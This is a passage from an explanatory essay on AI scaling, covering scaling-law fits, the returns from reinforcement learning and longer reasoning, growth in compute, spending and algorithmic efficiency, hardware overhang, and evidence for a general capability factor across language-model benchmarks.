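- The exponent, 0.05, determines how quickly the loss falls.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss requires 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, because (2^20)^0.05 = 2.

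This formula can't hold forever, since it allows the loss to approach zero, which is impossible with human writing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. No model could get below it.
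- N is the number of weights, and A / N^α is the extra loss that arises because a network of limited size can only approximate the patterns in language.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B / D^β is the extra loss that arises because training stops after a limited amount of text.
- A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34, β at 0.28 and E at 1.69.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so compute, C, is roughly 6ND. The last two terms of the formula add up to the reducible loss. If the developer chooses N and D to minimize this loss for a given amount of compute, it falls in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ / (α + β), which is about −0.15.

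Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found mistakes in the fitting (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original formula did not fit them. The published constants had too few decimal places, and the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are 1.82 for E, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. The three sets of estimates give very different impressions of how much extra compute improves performance.

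| Estimate | What falls | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | The whole loss | 11% | About 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss above a floor of 1.69 | 30% | About 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss above a floor of 1.82 | 34% | About 50 times |

Most of the gap between the first row and the others arises because the formulas measure different quantities. The exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss, much of which no amount of compute can remove. Applying it to the reducible loss alone would make the returns look far worse than Hoffmann's experiments suggest. But the whole loss must also fall more and more slowly as it approaches the level that compute can't reduce.

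The two research groups also disagreed about how to use additional compute. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data by a factor of about three each. They tested this advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

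A later paper, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), finds that the formula describes the original data well, but that its predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in compute between those models and the original ones widens.

### Why people read the same curve differently

The philosopher Toby Ord made the sceptical case in January 2025. He pointed out that, on Kaplan's figures, halving the loss takes a million times the compute, and that computer scientists normally treat such steeply rising compute requirements as a sign of brute force. By his figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and in most areas of life people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing returns, with each doubling of model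 size or data lowering the loss by only a few percent.

Supporters can accept all of these numbers, because users care about task performance, which can improve a lot when loss falls slightly. For example, Besiroglu's corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

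A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in ability, partly because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are unimportant. For example, one token in a thousand might require real understanding, such as the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right answer on these tokens from 1% to 90%, its loss on them falls from 4.6 to 0.1. But its average loss falls by only 0.0045, or about 0.2% if the average was 2.

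Long tasks also magnify small differences in per-step accuracy. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step calculation, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes correctly in 0.6% of attempts. Raising per-step accuracy to 99% increases that to 37%, even though it lowers the average loss on those steps by only about 0.04.

Experiments outside language support this too. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes models trained to generate images and then adapted to classify them. Their classification kept improving smoothly even as the loss on generating images approached its lower limit.

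A fall in loss doesn't guarantee a useful gain. A fall of 0.0045 could come from slightly better guesses about commas, and the loss formula doesn't distinguish that from a more useful improvement. Ord accepted that AI companies had room to multiply their spending thousands of times, and that the eventual benefits might justify it. Both sides can agree on the cost of a given fall in loss, so much of the dispute is about how much that fall is worth.

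### What reinforcement learning buys

*Three Observations* combines training compute, data and inference compute into one quantity called resources, but their returns differ. By 2025, Ord thought larger pre-training runs were producing much smaller practical gains than the industry had expected, though he did not claim that the scaling law for loss had failed. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and soon withdrew it. Critics replied that a tenfold increase was too small to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

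Developers had meanwhile turned to reinforcement learning, and in October 2025 Ord estimated how well it scaled. He used two OpenAI charts of how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students. Using about 100 times as much inference compute, which let the model reason for longer, raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Matching the gain from a threefold increase in inference compute therefore took about a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

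Increasing reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because developers used so little of it that even a large increase added little to total training compute. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. But once reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 model was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in July 2025. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over and that further progress from compute would come mostly from longer reasoning.

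The estimate rests on a few charts from one company, mostly about contest mathematics. It also describes reinforcement learning as developers practised it in 2024 and 2025, and a better training method could make performance improve more for the same increase in computing power.

Ord also asked where the first reasoning models' gains had come from. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could reason at length, with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its starting point. On MATH level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition problems, the newer model scored 34 percentage points higher. Better answers at the same length accounted for 6 of those points, and reasoning up to 30 times as long accounted for the other 28, or 82% of the gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a test of graduate-level science and 92% on a mock version of the AIME. Two researchers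 at Epoch AI had earlier attributed the gains about equally to training and longer reasoning.

Any split of the gain between training and longer reasoning is partly arbitrary, since the gain needed both. The older model would probably not have gained 28 points from 30 times as much text, because it had not learned to use the extra length. Ord's figures do show how much of the gain has to be paid for again with every answer.

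### How far longer reasoning goes

A much larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI use far more computing power than benchmarks usually allow. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. In every attempt, it could submit answers repeatedly. When a run became too long, the model replaced its earlier work with a summary and continued.

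The last column below divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases between the usual budget and the one tested, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
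| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks flat in the fourth column because its usual budget was already close to the maximum tested. HealthBench scores, however, did not improve even with more than 600 times the usual budget. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it has no comparable way to check medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that such opportunities to check and revise explain much of the difference, though they warn that another set-up might produce gains on HealthBench.

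These gains are somewhat inflated because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no means of identifying it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Hard problems remain harder than simple ones even when a model reasons more. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests whether models can find particular sequences in long texts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better as it produced more tokens, but at every token budget it did much worse on the harder versions of the task than on the basic one.

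Extra inference compute also helps more when the underlying model is better. AISI runs a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, but a large budget was not enough by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) stopped making progress well before its tokens ran out, while Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) got much further under the same rules.

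McFadyen and colleagues' results don't fit well with Ord's worry that more compute would soon bring little except longer reasoning. If progress after 2025 had come only from longer reasoning, newer models would have needed more tokens to do better. On all six benchmarks analysed in this way, newer models solved more tasks, and on five they solved tasks within their reach more reliably. On four of the six, they also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. So the models themselves kept improving, though the study can't show how much of this came from extra training compute and how much from better algorithms or data. AISI also notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

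As in chess, the apparent size of the gains depends on the units used. Percentage scores rise roughly with the logarithm of inference compute, but the length of task that a model can complete rises faster. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

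### Paying for every answer

A gain from longer reasoning costs more to provide to many users than a gain from training. Suppose a company spends an extra $100 million on training and the model then answers 10 billion questions. The improvement costs one cent per answer. If the company instead makes every one-cent answer 30 times as long, each answer costs 30 cents, and the extra bill for the same 10 billion questions is $2.9 billion. The difference grows with the number of questions, because the training cost is fixed while longer reasoning adds 29 cents to every answer.

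Bills can also rise because models take on larger tasks, which is less worrying. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this case, in which a human would also charge more, from inference scaling, in which a model uses more compute relative to what a human would charge for the same task. AISI found that, at least in cybersecurity and software engineering, the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A model that spends ten times as much on a job that would take a person ten times as long has not become worse value. Ord's objection applies mainly to inference scaling, where the extra tokens go into the same questions as before.

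Falling prices weaken the objection further. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Altman's claim in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Altman sells AI, so this may be optimistic. But at that rate, an answer that costs 30 times too much today would be affordable in about 18 months. High inference costs would then delay the wide use of a new ability but not prevent it. AISI similarly notes that as the cost per token falls, many more people can afford the large token budgets that were at first limited to well-funded users.

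A mathematical proof or a working program can take an enormous amount of reasoning to produce, but once it exists, people can use it as often as they like. Developers can also reuse the reasoning itself by using it to train a model that needs less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it used its R1 reasoning model to improve its V3 model.

Cheaper tokens do not altogether remove the trade-off between longer answers and more answers, because they make short answers cheaper too. An answer that uses 30 times as many tokens as another still costs 30 times as much, so a company with a fixed budget must still choose between answering one question at great length and 30 briefly.

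## Effective compute: hardware, algorithms, speed and copies

The supply of computing power is fixed in the short run but grows a great deal over a few years. Companies buy more chips, and researchers find ways to get the same result with fewer operations, so chip statistics alone understate how fast the resources behind AI grow.

Effective compute combines the two. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the old method's score with a third of the calculation, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10^26. Growth rates multiply in the same way. If compute grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times a year, then effective compute grows

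2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year.

At these rates, compute alone doubles about every nine months and effective compute about every four months. After three years, compute has grown 16-fold and effective compute about 420-fold. These are increases in an input, and loss falls only slowly as compute rises, so a model with 420 times the effective compute is not 420 times better.

### Chips, agents and training runs

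Epoch AI's estimates of the growth in compute range from 2.5 to 5 times a year, depending on what is measured. The lowest estimate is for chip sales. According to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI says a lull between chip generations could also explain the apparent slowdown. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips as of the quarter that ended in July 2026.

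Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The two can differ because a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching weights and earlier text from memory, and faster arithmetic helps little if the memory can't keep up. The index behind the estimate, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), therefore compares chips on memory and on communication between chips as well as on operations per second.

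The largest training runs have grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Our World in Data puts the growth for all notable AI models since 2010 at about 4.3 times a year. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers devote a growing share of that supply to their largest runs or let them go on for longer. If the largest run uses 2% of the world's capacity and that share doubles every year, it will reach 100% in less than six years.

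The known record for training compute has recently grown much more slowly than five times a year. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than double. At five times a year, the record would have grown more than sixfold in those 14 months. But about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so the true record may be higher.

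### Money, power and text

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Their computing power doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Computing power therefore grew 2.5 times a year while spending doubled, so a dollar bought only about 1.26 times as much computing as it had a year earlier. Most of the growth came from bigger budgets, so it can't continue indefinitely.

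Companies' capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that producing compute fast enough for scaling to continue would take dramatic economic changes. Five more annual doublings would bring spending to $32 trillion, about as much as the US economy now produces in a year. Companies may run short of cash well before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

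Revenue could postpone the limit. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Developers are spending as though they expect such growth. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

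Electricity sets a similar limit. In March 2025, the leading supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. AI computing worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's consumption. If the total is 30 gigawatts and doubles every year, it will pass the average consumption of the whole United States, about 500 gigawatts, in just over four years. Power stations and transmission lines often take longer than that to plan and build.

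The supply of text is different, because money can't make people write much faster. Hoffmann's advice is to increase model size and data equally, so 100 times the compute requires 10 times the text. Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a pre-training run with as much compute as GPT-6 Astra used in total would need about 56 trillion tokens, and a run with 100 times that compute would need about 560 trillion. Developers can reuse text or have models write more of it, and reinforcement learning lets a model generate some of its own practice material. A shortage of text would therefore change, and probably reduce, the gains from additional compute, but it wouldn't stop anyone from buying more.

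All this makes growth of 2.5 times a year plausible for a few more years but not for a decade, unless AI transforms the economy that pays for it. If spending stopped rising, better hardware would still multiply compute by 1.26 each year. With efficiency tripling every year, effective compute would then grow 3.8 times a year, about half the original rate of 7.5. But this assumes that algorithms would keep improving just as fast without the extra compute.

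### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It extends the usual scaling law to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly growth of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress than better methods did.

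A later estimate uses benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, S, for each model, and related it to training compute, F:

S = k ln F + b

- k is the gain in score from more compute when the method stays the same. They estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used a single training recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168.
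- b is the quality of the method. Among the leading models, it rose by about 0.297 a year.

If S is held constant, the compute required falls by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168) each year, or about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, because k varies from one family to another. The estimated gain is 5 times a year for the original Llama models, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to 50 times. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

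Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption and found that it fails for the most important innovation of the period. They first looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and Besiroglu's estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments left out, such as better data, brought the total to about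 76, far below 22,000.

Scale explained much of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the two trends are extended to the training budgets of 2023, switching to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's better division of compute between model and data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of roughly 3,400, within a factor of 7 of the original estimate. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and Hoffmann's division, both of which save more compute in larger training runs.

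A small developer therefore gained far less from the same discoveries. At 10^16 FLOP, methods may have become only 20 times more efficient over the period, whereas hardware following Moore's Law becomes 32 times more efficient in ten years.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In a "mixture of experts", only part of the network processes each token, which roughly doubles a transformer's efficiency at any scale. Suppose a company trains a larger model of this kind every year and never changes the method. Its methods would seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

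The reconstruction's figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation from experiments in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the trends is 25% wider or narrower. However, researchers have put much less work into tuning LSTMs at scale than into tuning transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap by more than 25%. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

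Even with this result, algorithms could still improve if compute stopped growing. A new design that beat the transformer as clearly as the transformer beat the LSTM would help immediately at today's scale. But the 2.5 and the 3 can't simply be multiplied, because part of the 3 depends on the 2.5 and would shrink with it. If spending on chips levelled off, effective compute would probably grow by less than 3.8 times a year.

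### Better, faster or more numerous

A developer with more chips can train a better model, run the same model faster, or run more copies of it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an extreme version of each. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.

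The three uses compete for chips. Under Hoffmann's division of compute between model size and training data, 100 times the training compute produces a model with 10 times as many weights, and generating each token takes about 10 times the computation. A developer that also has 100 times as many chips for inference can therefore run only about 10 times as many copies, although each copy is better.

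Making one copy much faster is the hardest of the three. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a developer can't divide a single answer among 1,000 chips as easily as 1,000 answers. Extra chips speed up one answer only until passing data between them takes longer than the calculation they save. Running more copies takes little except more hardware. Li and Bye estimate that two years of chip production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. They base this on the expected supply of memory chips, the main bottleneck. Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Hours are a crude measure, though, because the quality of agents' work varies and employers may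 not have enough suitable work for them.

The three uses also overlap. When a task has a time limit, extra speed can improve quality. For example, the same chess program plays better on a faster machine.

### Hardware waiting for software

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what would happen if hardware kept getting cheaper while the software for human-level AI remained undiscovered. They argued that a long delay would make the eventual transition more abrupt, because large amounts of cheap hardware would be available to run the software as soon as it was developed. People now call this a hardware overhang.

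Suppose that the first human-level program needs a $1 million computer, and that the price of computing halves every two years. A project with $100 million can run 100 copies at once. If the discovery comes 20 years later, the same computer costs about $1,000, and the same budget pays for about 100,000 copies. The program would be no more intelligent, but its arrival would matter much more. If McCarthy was right that the computers of his day were already fast enough, the surplus of computing power, or overhang, would now be enormous.

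Language models have not followed this pattern very closely. Their developers improved software and hardware together, rather than discovering the software while the hardware lay idle, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got larger. Few chips are idle now, either. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is probably near if present trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts, and that it would raise the price of using the best models.

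A milder overhang remains, because training a model takes so much more computation than running one copy of it. Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the chips that trained a model on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days could, in principle, write 150 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is enough to run about 350,000 copies continuously at 50 tokens per second each. Memory limits would reduce the number, but a developer that had just trained a human-level model would still own enough hardware to run a large workforce. However, the same chips would probably already have been running a slightly weaker model in similar numbers, so the only abrupt change would be the improvement from one model to the next.

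That difference could still be large. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. Researchers who test ideas only in small experiments would discard such an algorithm. If someone eventually tried it at full scale, it could immediately use hardware that had accumulated over years, much as Shulman and Sandberg described.

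### A thousand times faster, or a thousand copies

Suppose a laboratory can have either one competent researcher who works 1,000 times faster than normal or 1,000 copies of that researcher working at normal speed. Both options supply 1,000 days of thought per day. The table shows how long four jobs would take with each option, ignoring the time the copies would spend coordinating.

| Job | One researcher at normal speed | One researcher, 1,000 times faster | 1,000 copies at normal speed |
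|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1,000 unrelated reports, one day each | 1,000 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Work through a proof in 1,000 one-day steps, each based on the last | 1,000 days | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| Do 900 days of separable work and 100 days of dependent steps | 1,000 days | 1 day | About 101 days |
| Plan an experiment in 10 dependent one-day steps, then wait 90 days for cells to grow | 100 days | About 90 days | 100 days |

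The copies match the fast researcher on the reports and are useless for the proof, where 999 of them have to wait for the one who is working on the current step. The third job follows a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, n copies finish it

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

times as fast as one. With s = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the speed-up is only 9.9, and no number of copies could raise it above 10. The cells defeat both options, because they grow no faster for a researcher who thinks faster.

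A researcher who works ten times faster never finishes later than ten copies working at normal speed, since one fast mind can do separable jobs one after another. But hardware supplies copies much more readily than speed, so the value of more chips depends heavily on how much of the work can be split up. Much of research can be split up only in part. A team can test many ideas at once, but it needs the results before it can choose the next ones.

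The table also assumes that the researcher is able to do the job. Suppose one step of the proof needs an idea that the researcher would have in only one attempt in 1,000. A thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing it, so speed or copies can make up for limited ability, provided somebody can recognise the right idea when it appears. If the chance is one in a billion, 1,000 attempts raise it only to one in a million, and the laboratory would do better with a cleverer researcher. Copies of an AI model also share the same training and tend to share its blind spots, so their attempts are far from independent and the chance of success could be much lower than 63%.

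## Correlated test scores and the idea of a general factor

If the third premise is right and improvement in AI is broad, a model that does well on one test should usually do well on others. Language models show this pattern more strongly than people do. But psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what the pattern proves in people, and some explanations apply only to AI models.

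### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 when there is no straight-line relationship, and negative when one score tends to fall as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

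Spearman explained the pattern by a single quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. In its simplest form, the model is

x = λg + e.

- x is a person's score on one test, measured in standard deviations from the average.
- g is the general factor, which has one value for each person.
- λ is the test's loading, which is how strongly the score depends on g.
- e is everything specific to that test, including luck.

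Two tests that each have a loading of 0.7 on the general factor, g, correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and g accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in each. In people, the general factor typically accounts for a similar share, 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

Few psychologists dispute the statistics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that general factors calculated from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that the general factor, g, predicts job performance, education and health. Psychologists disagree about whether g causes anything. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and Arthur Jensen linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others regard it as a summary, like a stock-market index, which tracks share prices but doesn't cause them to rise.

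### The same pattern in language models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In an early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, explained the scores better than one. But comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the sample was also so small that the statistical fit fell short of the usual standards.

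Larger samples strengthened the evidence for a single factor. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, as in people, but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. In the same year, Ruan and colleagues reduced seven benchmark scores for 77 models to a few underlying dimensions. They used these dimensions and the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on other tasks.

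More recent analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). The table compares their main results with those of the earlier analyses.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33% of the shared variation, for the largest of three factors |
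| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Principal components | About 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% of the shared variation |

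Percentages from factor analysis and principal component analysis are not directly comparable. Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation of any kind, so its percentages are higher, especially when there are few tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, a single common factor accounts for 50% of the variation, but the first principal component accounts for 55% with ten tests and 60% with five.

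Ilić and Gignac accept that their choice of tests probably inflated the general factor. Three of the twelve tests measured knowledge of ethics, health and miscellaneous facts, and they correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. None of the twelve covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. However, Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. The correlations between the models' scores are also high because models don't get tired, so testers can give them thousands of questions and measure each ability with very little error. On the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

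### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the general factor to practical use. Few models have taken all the same tests, and a test that is hard enough for this year's models tells researchers nothing about those of 2020. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, therefore estimated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks together, from 1,324 scores. Their formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

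P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − D))).

- P is the predicted score, between 0 and 1.
- S is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

The formula gives an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Scores are flat near zero while a test is far too hard, rise steeply in the middle, and flatten again as models approach full marks. Examiners use similar curves to relate a student's ability to a question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply the curve to a whole benchmark, and a computer adjusts all the values of S, D and a until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones.

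Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 0.83, or 83%.

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score 93% on this easy test, so two years of progress raise the score by only ten percentage points. The same gap in capability produces a much larger difference in scores on a harder test. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score 3% and GPT-5 should score 65%.

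Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no natural zero, so this difference does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

The formula assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Two models with the same S should therefore get the same score on every test, whether it covers chemistry or the interpretation of photographs. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well. Its predictions account for 71% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Capability also predicts the logarithm of the time horizon, which played no part in calculating it. It accounts for 85% of the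 variation, compared with 75% for the science test GPQA Diamond alone. But capability and time horizons have both risen quickly, and any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate.

The index still has the problem of weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much, without adding any new information about the models.

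### A general factor without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Hanson relies on the same argument when he says that shared modules would be enough to produce a general factor.

Suppose that the mind contains 100 modules and that their quality varies independently, so that someone with a good module for one purpose is no more likely to have a good one for another. Each task draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their quality. Two tasks will share about 25 modules. If the quality of each module has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 50, and the covariance between the two scores, which comes entirely from the shared modules, is 25. The correlation is therefore

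25 / 50 = 0.5,

which is about what psychologists find in people.

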